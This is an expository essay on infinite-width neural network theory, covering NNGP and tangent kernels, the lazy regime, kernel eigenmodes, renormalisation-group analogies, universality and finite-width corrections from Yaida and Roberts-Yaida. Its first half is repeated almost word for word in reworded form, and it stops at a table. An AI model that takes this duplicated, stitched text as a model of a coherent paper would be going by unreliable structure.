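# Universality in neural networks beyond infinite-width kernel limits

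## Infinite-width kernels, renormalisation and three meanings of universality

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The width N is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on P example inputs with known correct outputs. Nobody can solve the training equations for a realistic network on paper, because millions of weights interact nonlinearly.

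If a neural network's width N goes to infinity while its weights keep their usual scale, the network becomes a kernel method and can be solved. A kernel method predicts the output at a new input from that input's similarity to each training example, as measured by a function K(x, x′) called the kernel. Theorists like this limit because so many of the network's details stop mattering. Physicists call this universality, and they explain it in magnets and fluids with a procedure called the renormalisation group (RG). But an infinitely wide network of this kind never learns features, meaning internal representations that change to suit the data, and many researchers credit feature learning with much of what deep networks can do. How much of the universality remains when networks do learn features?

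### Why wide random networks are Gaussian

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

Here x is an input of length 1, wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, and aᵢ is its output weight. Draw every weight independently from a standard normal distribution. For a fixed x, the output is then a sum of N independent random terms divided by √N, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian as N grows. The same argument covers the outputs at two inputs, or at any finite number of them. Their means are zero, so the covariance settles everything else:

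K(x, x′) = E[f(x) f(x′)] = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)]

This is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

Depth adds only a recursion. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, a review of the physics approach, go through it layer by layer. If the sums entering one layer are Gaussian with some covariance, the sums entering the next layer again combine many independent terms, so they are Gaussian too, and their covariance is the average of σ(h)σ(h′) over the previous Gaussian pair (h, h′). For some activation functions the average has a closed form. With the error function, an S-shaped curve, it is

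K₁(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin[ 2K₀(x, x′) / √((1 + 2K₀(x, x))(1 + 2K₀(x′, x′))) ]

where K₀ is the covariance one layer earlier. Two inputs with K₀ = 1 for each and 0.5 between them come out with variances of about 0.465 and a covariance of about 0.216. Their correlation has slipped from 0.5 to 0.47. Repeating the step gives the kernel of a network of any depth without simulating a single neuron.

Ringel and colleagues require N to be much larger than the number of inputs in a set for the outputs on that set to be jointly Gaussian. A layer of a few thousand neurons trained on a million images does not meet this condition, and they acknowledge in the same review that networks used in practice rarely reach the limit.

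### The tangent kernel and why it freezes

So far nothing has trained. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, each parameter θ_α moves downhill on the squared error. The chain rule converts this motion of the weights into a motion of the outputs:

df(x)/dt = −η Σ_ν Θ(x, x_ν) [f(x_ν) − y_ν]

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_α (∂f(x)/∂θ_α)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_α)

Here η is the learning rate, y_ν is the correct output for training input x_ν, and Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK measures how far the output at x shifts when a training step corrects the output at x′.

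These equations are exact at any width. The kernel of a particular finite network at a given moment in training is called the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, write it as a product of two Jacobians, which are tables of the derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter. A classifier with 1,000 classes therefore has a 1,000 × 1,000 block for each pair of inputs. Because the full kernel is so demanding to compute, several earlier studies instead used the derivatives of one output or of the sum of all outputs.

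In general Θ drifts as the weights move, and the equation for f is then as hard as the original problem. The two-layer network shows why the drift dies out at large width. Writing σ̇ for the slope of σ, its tangent kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ [σ(wᵢ·x)σ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² σ̇(wᵢ·x)σ̇(wᵢ·x′) x·x′]

For a fixed dataset, the derivative of f with respect to any one weight has a prefactor of 1/√N, so each neuron moves by an amount of order 1/√N over the whole of training. The output sums these N movements, each multiplied by another factor of 1/√N. Because the movements follow the gradient, they all push the output the same way, and their contributions add up to a change of order N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. With N = 10,000, each neuron moves by roughly 0.01, and the 10,000 contributions of 0.01 × 0.01 change the output by about 1. Random movements of the same size would mostly cancel and change the output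 by only about 0.01.

The kernel, by contrast, is an average over neurons. If each term changes by about 0.01, the average changes by at most that much. At infinite width it does not change at all, and because the neurons are independent, it equals its expected value whatever the random draw. Ringel and colleagues use a different convention, with weights of size 1/√N that move by 1/N, but the relative change is the same.

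That is a heuristic. Jacot and colleagues supplied the proof in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). As *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates the theorem for feedforward networks, the kernel converges, as all the widths go to infinity, to one that depends only on the number of layers, and it does so for every moment up to a fixed training time. (The choice of activation function stays fixed throughout.)

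Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, lay out an equivalent picture, which they credit to Chizat and colleagues. Near the initial weights θ₀ a smooth function is almost a straight line in its parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

The right-hand side is a linear model. Its features are the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀), which are set by the random initial weights and stay fixed during training. A wide enough network reaches zero training error while the linear approximation is still accurate, so the network and the linear model end up making nearly the same predictions. This is called the lazy regime. It turns a non-convex training problem into a convex one, which *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes as the basic idea of NTK theory and a cause of the renewed interest in kernel regression.

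The final prediction has a closed form. Write K_D for the P × P matrix of kernel values between training inputs and y for the list of correct outputs. The prediction of kernel regression at a new point x₀ is

f(x₀) = K(x₀, ·)(K_D + κI)⁻¹ y

where the ridge κ is a number that loosens the fit to the training data. Gradient flow leads to this formula with Θ in place of K and κ = 0, plus a leftover from the random initial function that averages to zero over many initialisations. The NNGP kernel comes back under a different kind of training. Add random noise to the gradient steps, add a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and wait for equilibrium. Ringel and colleagues show that the average prediction is then kernel regression with the NNGP kernel, and that the strength of the noise plays the part of κ. One infinitely wide network therefore has two kernels, and the training procedure decides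 which of them matters.

### Kernel modes, and what a fixed kernel can learn

A kernel makes some functions easy to learn and others hard. To find out which, solve for the functions φ_k that the kernel merely rescales when it averages over the distribution of inputs:

E_{x′}[K(x, x′) φ_k(x′)] = λ_k φ_k(x)

The φ_k are the kernel modes and the λ_k their eigenvalues. Any target function breaks up into modes, y(x) = Σ_k y_k φ_k(x), and so does the network's prediction, with coefficients f_k. In the simplest approximation that Ringel and colleagues derive, averaging over possible training sets leaves each mode to settle separately at the value of f_k that minimises

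f_k²/(2λ_k) + P(f_k − y_k)²/(2κ)

The left-hand term is the penalty for a coefficient that random networks rarely produce, and the right-hand term is the misfit to the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f_k = [λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)] · y_k

The fraction in brackets is the learned share of the mode. It equals one half when λ_k = κ/P, so the network needs about κ/λ_k examples to learn half of a mode. When κ/P = 0.1, the learned share is 1/1.1, or 91%, for a mode with eigenvalue 1 and 0.01/0.11, or 9%, for a mode with eigenvalue 0.01. Ten times as much data lowers κ/P to 0.01, which raises the first mode's share to 99% and the second's to 50%.

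| Eigenvalue λ | Learned at κ/P = 0.1 | Learned at κ/P = 0.01 | Learned at κ/P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

The formula holds when the typical squared error is well below the ridge. It fails as κ goes to zero, which is the case of plain gradient flow with the NTK. Better approximations, also in the review, keep the same fraction but replace κ with a larger effective ridge, because the modes that the network cannot learn act on the others like extra noise. The separation into independent modes is robust for high-dimensional inputs, but in low dimensions an error in one mode can leak into another.

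Raising one eigenvalue can only help its own mode, but it also raises the effective ridge, so every other mode is learned slightly less well. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) expresses this competition as a conservation law for a quantity called learnability. No kernel does well on every target, so the best choice is a kernel whose large eigenvalues correspond to the functions the task needs. A lazy network cannot choose its kernel from the data, because its architecture and initialisation have already fixed it.

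### Renormalisation, by way of a hot magnet

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a renormalisation step as two operations. Coarse-graining removes the finest details from a description, usually by averaging over them. Rescaling then adjusts the units so that the coarser description can be compared with the old one. Repeating the step produces a flow through the space of possible descriptions.

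In a magnet so hot that its atoms no longer influence one another, each atom has a spin of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Coarse-graining groups the atoms in pairs and keeps only the sum of each pair. Rescaling then divides that sum by √2, which keeps the standard deviation at 1. The result is −√2, 0 or √2, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Repeating both steps gives five possible values. After ten rounds, each block holds 1,024 atoms, and the distribution of its rescaled magnetisation is very nearly a bell curve.

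The bell curve is a fixed point because adding two independent Gaussian variables of variance 1 and dividing by √2 gives another Gaussian of variance 1. Physicists call a small disturbance to this fixed point irrelevant if it shrinks as the procedure is repeated. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of how far a distribution's shape departs from the Gaussian, is irrelevant in this sense. It starts at −2 for the single spins and halves at each round, which leaves about −0.002 after ten. A disturbance that grows is called relevant. If the spins point up slightly more often than down, their average grows by a factor of √2 per round, so an average of 0.01 becomes 0.32 after ten rounds and about 10 after twenty, when it is much larger than the random variation. The variance is called marginal because it neither grows nor shrinks.

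The fine-grained end of the flow, here the single atoms, is called the ultraviolet (UV), after light of short wavelength. The coarse end, here the large blocks, is called the infrared (IR). Universality means that different UV descriptions flow to the same IR description. If the atoms had three possible spin values, or a continuous range of them, with the same mean and variance, the large blocks would look the same.

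The output of the two-layer network is a sum over N neurons divided by √N, the same form that repeated pairing produces, and its excess kurtosis falls as 1/N. In this limited sense, the Gaussian limit of wide networks is already an example of RG.

When a magnet's atoms interact, each round of renormalisation also changes how strongly neighbouring blocks are coupled, and at one critical temperature correlations persist at every length scale. Different magnets near their critical points then follow power laws with the same exponents, even though their atoms have little in common.

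The distance between atoms provides a scale in a magnet, but a neural network has no equally obvious scale. Greenspan and colleagues list the eigenvalue of a kernel mode, the noise level in an image generator and the granularity of text as candidates, and they expect that a natural scale, if there is one, combines several. The meaning of "IR" depends on this choice. If the procedure removes modes with small eigenvalues, the IR consists of the modes the network can learn, whereas if it removes data, the IR is an untrained random network.

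### Three claims under one word

Universality in neural networks can mean that different networks share a limiting distribution, obey the same scaling laws, or learn the same features. None of these implies the others, and the lazy limit supports some much more strongly than others.

Infinite-width limits apply across many architectures. Ringel and colleagues state that every relevant architecture has a suitable Gaussian limit. The quantity taken to infinity is the width in fully connected networks, the number of channels in convolutional networks, and the number of attention heads in transformers. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs papers give the broadest version, and the title of the first states that wide feedforward or recurrent networks of any architecture are Gaussian processes. For the tangent kernel, Samarin and colleagues note that later work extended the result from fully connected networks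 to convolutional ones and beyond.

These networks share the form of the limit, but their kernels differ. A convolutional network and a fully connected one have different kernels and therefore different modes, so they will learn the same target at different speeds. Only smaller details have no effect in the limit. For example, replacing Gaussian weights with uniform ones of the same variance gives exactly the same NNGP kernel at infinite width.

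Shared scaling laws concern performance. Different networks share a scaling law if their error falls as a power of the amount of data, or of the size of the network, with the same exponent. The learned-share formula shows how this could happen for fixed kernels. Suppose the eigenvalues fall off as k⁻ᵃ and the squared target coefficients as k⁻ᵇ, with b above 1 and b − 1 below 2a. The network learns modes up to about k = (P/κ)^(1/a), and the remaining error is mostly the sum of the squared target coefficients beyond that point, which shrinks as (P/κ)^(−(b−1)/a). With a = b = 2 the exponent is one half, so a hundred times the data cuts the error tenfold. The exponent depends only on the two decay rates, so kernels with the same rates share it even if they differ in every other respect.

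However, the lazy limit does not guarantee that two architectures share them. And the exponents of real networks may have another origin. Greenspan and colleagues report work in which fixed-kernel networks followed the predicted laws but did not reach the best loss that feature-learning networks achieved with the same amount of computation.

The claim of shared features is that separate training runs arrive at the same internal representations. The lazy limit cannot explain such agreement, because its representations remain the random ones it began with. Samarin and colleagues point out that this fits badly with the usual intuition that networks learn good representations. Whether real trained networks stay close to their initial kernels is an empirical question.

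As Ringel and colleagues observe, the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so it treats all directions alike. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the d independent linear functions of the input must therefore share one eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x), which we can set to 1, so each linear mode has an eigenvalue of at most 1/d. For d = 1,000, the network needs at least 1,000κ examples to learn half of a target that is linear in a single coordinate. A quadratic pattern shares its eigenvalue with about 500,000 modes, so learning half of it takes at least 500,000κ examples. A network that learns features could need fewer examples by turning its weights towards the one coordinate that matters, but a frozen kernel cannot favour that coordinate over the other 999.

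Ringel and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering transformers' performance. If a linear equation described every trained transformer, transformers would be linear models, but decades of work on linear models never produced comparable performance. That track record doesn't prove the conclusion, but I doubt many theorists would reject it.

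## Infinite-width kernels, renormalisation and three meanings of universality

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights, arranged in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on P example inputs with known correct outputs. The width N is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. Nobody can solve the equations of training for a realistic network on paper, because millions of weights interact nonlinearly.

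A neural network becomes solvable when its width N goes to infinity while the weights keep their customary scale. In this limit it is a kernel method, which predicts the output at a new input from that input's similarity to each training example, as measured by a function K(x, x′) called the kernel. Theorists like this limit because so many details of the network stop mattering. Physicists call this universality, and they explain it in magnets and fluids with a procedure called the renormalisation group (RG). But an infinitely wide network of this kind never learns features, meaning internal representations that change to suit the data, and many researchers credit feature learning with much of what deep networks can do. This raises the question of how much of the universality remains in networks that do learn features.

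### Why wide random networks are Gaussian

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

Here x is an input of length 1, wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, and aᵢ is its output weight. Draw every weight independently from a standard normal distribution. For a fixed x, the output is then a sum of N independent random terms divided by √N, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian as N grows. The same argument covers the outputs at two inputs, or at any finite number of them. Their means are zero, so the covariance settles everything else:

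K(x, x′) = E[f(x) f(x′)] = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)]

This is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

Depth adds only a recursion. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, a review of the physics approach, go through it layer by layer. If the sums entering one layer are Gaussian with some covariance, the sums entering the next layer again combine many independent terms. They are Gaussian too, and their covariance is the average of σ(h)σ(h′) over the previous Gaussian pair (h, h′). For some activation functions the average has a closed form. With the error function, an S-shaped curve, it is

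K₁(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin[ 2K₀(x, x′) / √((1 + 2K₀(x, x))(1 + 2K₀(x′, x′))) ]

where K₀ is the covariance one layer earlier. Two inputs with K₀ = 1 for each and 0.5 between them come out with variances of about 0.465 and a covariance of about 0.216. Their correlation has slipped from 0.5 to 0.47. Repeating the step gives the kernel of a network of any depth without simulating a single neuron.

For the outputs on a whole set of inputs to be jointly Gaussian, Ringel and colleagues require N to be much larger than the number of inputs in the set. A layer of a few thousand neurons trained on a million images does not meet this condition, and they concede that networks used in practice rarely reach the limit.

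### The tangent kernel and why it freezes

So far the network is untrained. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, each parameter θ_α moves downhill on the squared error. The chain rule converts this motion of the weights into a motion of the outputs:

df(x)/dt = −η Σ_ν Θ(x, x_ν) [f(x_ν) − y_ν]

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_α (∂f(x)/∂θ_α)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_α)

The learning rate is η, and y_ν is the correct output for training input x_ν. The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how far the output at x shifts when a training step corrects the output at x′.

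These equations are exact at any width. The kernel of a particular finite network at a particular moment in training is called the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). In *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022) write it as a product of two Jacobians, which are tables of the derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter. A classifier with 1,000 classes therefore has a 1,000 × 1,000 block for each pair of inputs. To reduce the computation, several earlier studies instead used the derivatives of one output, or of the sum of all outputs.

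In general Θ drifts as the weights move, and the equation for f is then as hard as the original problem. The two-layer network shows why the drift dies out at large width. Writing σ̇ for the slope of σ, its tangent kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ [σ(wᵢ·x)σ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² σ̇(wᵢ·x)σ̇(wᵢ·x′) x·x′]

For a fixed dataset, training moves each neuron by an amount of order 1/√N, because the derivative of f with respect to any one weight carries the prefactor 1/√N. The output sums N of these movements, each multiplied by another factor of 1/√N. Because the gradient makes every movement push the output the same way, the contributions add up to a change of order N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. With N = 10,000, each neuron moves by roughly 0.01, and 10,000 contributions of 0.01 × 0.01 change the output by about 1. Random movements of the same size would mostly cancel and shift the output by only about 0.01.

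The kernel is an average over neurons. If each term changes by about 0.01, the average cannot change by much more than that, and at infinite width it does not change. Because the average is over so many independent neurons, it also equals its expected value whatever the random draw. Ringel and colleagues use a different convention, in which weights of size 1/√N move by 1/N, but the relative change is the same.

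That is a heuristic. Jacot and colleagues supplied the proof in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). As *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates the theorem for feedforward networks, the kernel converges, as all the widths go to infinity, to one that depends only on the number of layers, and it does so for every moment up to a fixed training time. (The choice of activation function stays fixed throughout.)

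Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, lay out an equivalent picture, which they credit to Chizat and colleagues. Near the initial weights θ₀ a smooth function is almost a straight line in its parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀), fixed by the random initial weights. A wide enough network reaches zero training error before it leaves the region where this linear approximation is accurate, so after training the network and the linear model make nearly the same predictions. This is called the lazy regime. It turns a non-convex training problem into a convex one, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) credits the result with a revival of research on kernel regression.

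The final prediction has a closed form. Write K_D for the P × P matrix of kernel values between training inputs and y for the list of correct outputs. The prediction of kernel regression at a new point x₀ is

f(x₀) = K(x₀, ·)(K_D + κI)⁻¹ y

where the ridge κ is a number that loosens the fit to the training data. Gradient flow leads to this formula with Θ in place of K and κ = 0, plus a leftover from the random initial function that averages to zero over many initialisations. The NNGP kernel comes back under a different kind of training. Add random noise to the gradient steps, add a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and wait for equilibrium. Ringel and colleagues show that the average prediction is then kernel regression with the NNGP kernel, and that the strength of the noise plays the part of κ. One infinitely wide network therefore has two kernels, and the training procedure decides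 which of them matters.

### Kernel modes, and what a fixed kernel can learn

A kernel makes some functions easy to learn and others hard. To find out which, solve for the functions φ_k that the kernel merely rescales when it averages over the distribution of inputs:

E_{x′}[K(x, x′) φ_k(x′)] = λ_k φ_k(x)

The φ_k are the kernel modes and the λ_k their eigenvalues. Any target function breaks up into modes, y(x) = Σ_k y_k φ_k(x), and so does the network's prediction, with coefficients f_k. In the simplest approximation that Ringel and colleagues derive, averaging over possible training sets leaves each mode to settle separately at the value of f_k that minimises

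f_k²/(2λ_k) + P(f_k − y_k)²/(2κ)

The left-hand term is the penalty for a coefficient that random networks rarely produce, and the right-hand term is the misfit to the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f_k = [λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)] · y_k

The fraction in brackets is the learned share of the mode. It equals one half when λ_k = κ/P, so the network needs about κ/λ_k examples to learn half of the mode. If κ/P = 0.1, the network learns 1/1.1, or 91%, of a mode with eigenvalue 1, and 0.01/0.11, or 9%, of a mode with eigenvalue 0.01. Ten times the data lowers κ/P to 0.01, which raises these shares to 99% and 50%.

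| Eigenvalue λ | Learned at κ/P = 0.1 | Learned at κ/P = 0.01 | Learned at κ/P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

The formula holds when the typical squared error is well below the ridge κ. It fails as κ goes to zero, which is the case of plain gradient flow with the NTK. Better approximations keep the same fraction but replace κ with a larger effective ridge, because the modes that the network cannot learn act like extra noise on the others. The separation into independent modes is robust for high-dimensional inputs, but in low dimensions an error in one mode can affect another.

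Raising one eigenvalue of the kernel also raises the effective ridge, so the kernel learns that eigenvalue's mode better and every other mode slightly worse. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) relates this competition between modes to a conservation law for a quantity it calls learnability. No kernel does well on every target, and the best option is a kernel whose large eigenvalues correspond to the functions the task needs. A lazy network cannot choose its kernel from the data, because its architecture and initialisation fix the kernel before training.

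### Renormalisation, by way of a hot magnet

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a renormalisation step as two operations. Coarse-graining removes the finest details from a description, for instance by averaging over them. Rescaling then adjusts the units so that the coarser description can be compared with the old one. Repeating the step produces a flow through the space of possible descriptions.

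In a sufficiently hot magnet, the atoms no longer influence one another, and each has a spin of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Coarse-graining groups the atoms in pairs and keeps only the sum of each pair. Rescaling then divides each sum by √2, so that the standard deviation stays at 1. The result is −√2, 0 or √2, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Repeating both steps gives five possible values. After ten rounds, each block holds 1,024 atoms, and the distribution of its rescaled magnetisation is very nearly a bell curve.

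The Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 is a fixed point, because adding two independent variables drawn from it and dividing by √2 gives a variable with the same distribution. Physicists call a small disturbance to the fixed point irrelevant if it shrinks when this procedure is repeated, relevant if it grows, and marginal if it does neither. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of how far a distribution's shape departs from the Gaussian, is irrelevant. It starts at −2 for the single spins and halves each round, which leaves about −0.002 after ten rounds. A slight preference for pointing up is relevant. It grows by a factor of √2 per round, so an average spin of 0.01 becomes 0.32 after ten rounds and about 10 after twenty, by which point it dominates the distribution. A change in the variance is marginal.

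The fine-grained end of the flow, here the single atoms, is called the ultraviolet (UV), after light of short wavelength. The coarse end, here the large blocks, is called the infrared (IR). Universality means that different UV descriptions flow to the same IR description. If the atoms had three possible spin values, or a continuous range of them, with the same mean and variance, the large blocks would look the same.

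The output of the two-layer network is a sum over N neurons divided by √N, the same form that repeated pairing produces, and its excess kurtosis falls as 1/N. In this limited sense, the Gaussian limit of wide networks is already an example of RG.

When a magnet's atoms interact, each round also changes the strength of the coupling between neighbouring blocks. At a critical temperature, correlations persist at every length. Magnets with very different atoms can then have the same power-law exponents near their critical points.

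A neural network has no scale as obvious as the distance between atoms in a magnet. Greenspan and colleagues list the eigenvalue of a kernel mode, the noise level in an image generator and the granularity of text as candidates, and they expect that a natural scale, if there is one, combines several. The choice even affects what "IR" means. When the procedure removes modes with small eigenvalues, the IR consists of the modes the network can learn, but when it removes data instead, the IR is an untrained random network.

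### Three claims under one word

Universality in neural networks can mean that different networks share a limiting distribution, that they obey the same scaling laws, or that they learn the same features. These are separate claims, and the lazy limit supports some much more strongly than others.

Infinite-width theory has succeeded in finding limits that many architectures share. Ringel and colleagues state that every relevant architecture has a suitable Gaussian limit, reached by taking to infinity the width of fully connected networks, the number of channels in convolutional networks, or the number of attention heads in transformers. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs papers give the broadest version, and the first states in its title that wide feedforward or recurrent networks of any architecture are Gaussian processes. Samarin and colleagues note that later work extended the tangent-kernel result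 from fully connected networks to more general ones, including convolutional networks.

These networks share the form of the limit, but their kernels differ. A convolutional network and a fully connected one have different kernels, hence different modes, and will learn the same target at different speeds. Only smaller details drop out of the limit. For example, replacing Gaussian weights with uniform ones of the same variance leaves the infinitely wide network's NNGP kernel unchanged.

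Shared scaling laws concern performance. Networks share a scaling law if their error falls as a power of the amount of data, or of network size, with the same exponent. The learned-share formula shows how this could happen for fixed kernels. Suppose the eigenvalues fall off as k⁻ᵃ and the squared target coefficients as k⁻ᵇ, with b above 1 and b − 1 below 2a. The network learns modes up to about k = (P/κ)^(1/a), and the remaining error scales with the part of the target beyond that point, as (P/κ)^(−(b−1)/a). With a = b = 2 the exponent is one half, so a hundred times the data cuts the error tenfold. The exponent depends only on the two decay rates, so kernels that share those rates share the exponent, even if they differ in every other respect.

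The lazy limit doesn't guarantee that two architectures share them, though. The scaling of real networks may also have another origin. Greenspan and colleagues report work in which fixed-kernel networks followed the predicted laws but didn't match the best loss that feature-learning networks achieved for a given amount of computation.

The claim that networks share features means that separate training runs arrive at the same internal representations. The lazy limit cannot explain such features, because its representations stay as they were at random initialisation. Samarin and colleagues point out that this fits badly with the usual intuition that networks learn good representations. Whether real trained networks stay close to their initial kernels has to be measured.

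The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, as Ringel and colleagues observe, so it treats all directions alike. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the d independent linear functions of the input must share one eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x), and if this is set to 1, each linear mode has an eigenvalue of at most 1/d. For d = 1,000, a target proportional to one coordinate therefore needs at least 1,000κ examples before the network has learned half of it. A quadratic pattern belongs to a family of about 500,000 modes and, for the same reason, needs at least 500,000κ. A network that learns features could need fewer examples for the linear target, because it could turn its weights towards the one coordinate that matters.

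Ringel and colleagues are sceptical for a simpler reason. If a linear equation described every trained transformer, then transformers would be linear models, yet extensive work on linear models has never matched their performance. Although this argument rests on past results rather than a theorem, it is hard to dismiss.

Claims that networks learn "the same features" need some care. Greenspan and colleagues describe a comparison between networks that learned steadily and networks that grokked, meaning that they memorised the training data and only later, quite suddenly, began to generalise. Both kinds may learn the same underlying features but encode them with markedly different efficiency.

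### Three ways past the limit

Three bodies of theory try to recover what the lazy limit leaves out. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) develops the first, which takes infinite width "only as a starting point" and adds corrections governed by the ratio of depth to width. The second changes how the weights and learning rates scale with the width N, so that individual neurons still move noticeably at infinite width. The third keeps the width finite and calculates how the training data rescale the kernel or align it with the directions relevant to the task.

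## View 1: the Gaussian limit plus corrections in width and depth

The most conservative way past infinite width is to keep the limit and calculate what it leaves out. Physicists treat weakly interacting particles like this. They solve the problem without the interactions, then add the effect of the interactions as a series in powers of a small number, and they call the method perturbation theory. For a network the small number is 1/N, and the distribution of the trained function f becomes

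p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/N + p₂(f)/N² + …

where p₀ is the Gaussian distribution at infinite width. Roberts and Yaida stop after p₁. That one term already brings back feature learning, and it makes the result depend on the training algorithm, as it does in practice. The approach has an obvious appeal. Most networks in use are much wider than they are deep, so the corrections ought to be small. Nor does the theory have free parameters to fit, because the architecture, the initial weights, the data and the training procedure determine every term.

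### From one layer to the next

Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, calculated the correction for untrained, fully connected networks by following the random signal layer by layer. The signal at each neuron is its preactivation h, the weighted sum that enters the neuron before σ acts. Every weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance C_W/N, where C_W is a constant that the network's designer chooses. In the first layer, the number of input coordinates replaces N. Biases, the constants that many networks add to each weighted sum, are zero for now.

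First-layer preactivations are exactly Gaussian at any width, because each is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers. In the second layer the incoming signals are themselves random. Hold the first layer's weights fixed and redraw only the second layer's, and the second-layer preactivations are again exactly Gaussian, with variance

G = (C_W/N) Σⱼ σ(hⱼ)²

where the hⱼ are the preactivations of the first layer. Redrawing the first layer changes G. Over all random networks, a second-layer preactivation therefore follows a mixture of bell curves, some narrow and some broad, and the mixture has heavier tails than a single bell curve of the same variance. The excess is

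E[h⁴] − 3E[h²]² = 3 Var(G)

and it would be zero for a Gaussian. Since G is an average over N independent neurons, its variance is proportional to 1/N, and so is the non-Gaussian part of the distribution.

All neurons in the second layer share G. If one has a large preactivation, G is probably large, so the others probably have large preactivations too. Physicists call this dependence an interaction. It disappears at infinite width, where G is fixed.

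For the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(h) = max(0, h), setting C_W = 2 keeps the mean of G the same in every layer. One layer of ReLU neurons then produces a relative variance Var(G)/E[G]² of 5/N. For a linear network, where σ(h) = h and C_W = 1, the relative variance from one layer is 2/N.

The third layer inherits this fluctuation and adds one of its own. Yaida's recursion for the four-point correlation has these two terms. The four-point correlation is the average product of four preactivations, minus the value that a Gaussian would give. At order 1/N it accounts for the whole departure from a Gaussian shape, because the corresponding quantities for six or more preactivations are of order 1/N² or smaller. (The two-point correlation, which is the kernel, can also pick up a correction of order 1/N.) In linear and ReLU networks each layer passes on the inherited part undiminished, so the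 contributions add up:

Var(G)/E[G]² ≈ c (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + …)

The sum has one term for each hidden layer, and c is 2 for linear networks and 5 for ReLU networks. If all the hidden layers have width N, the sum is c(L − 1)/N.

Each layer adds to the excess kurtosis, whereas each round of coarse-graining in the hot magnet halved it. Yaida compares the layers to the scales of a renormalisation flow, and the four-point correlation to a coupling whose strength changes with scale. How much of the renormalisation group carries over to networks is a separate question.

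To test the theory, Yaida fed one image of a handwritten digit into networks with two hidden layers, of widths N and 2N, and drew a million sets of random weights for each N. The calculated distribution of outputs matched the sampled one down to N of about 10 for linear networks and about 30 for ReLU. The formula explains this difference, because the relative variance c(1/N + 1/2N) is similar at those widths, 0.30 for the linear network and 0.25 for ReLU. In both cases, the first correction is adequate until the relative variance reaches roughly a quarter.

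Finite width can also improve predictions. Yaida conditioned random networks with one hidden layer and activation σ(h) = h² on small sets of digit images, and the calculated accuracy on 10,000 test images peaked at a finite width. The correction helped prevent overfitting when there were few training examples. But the leading correction to the average prediction vanishes for deep linear networks, and Yaida calls for larger experiments before drawing general conclusions.

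### The ratio of depth to width

Each layer adds to a network's deviation from the Gaussian limit, so the deviation depends on the depth L as well as the width N. Roberts and Yaida, whose book grew out of work with Boris Hanin, find that each term in the series is about L/N times the previous one. For a linear network, they also calculate exactly that each layer multiplies the average of G² by 1 + 2/N. The same calculation for ReLU gives 1 + 5/N, which we can use to check the accuracy of the first correction in two networks of very different shape.

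| ReLU network | L/N | Relative variance of G, first correction only | Relative variance of G, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, width 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| 100 layers, width 128 | 0.78 | 3.9 | 43 |

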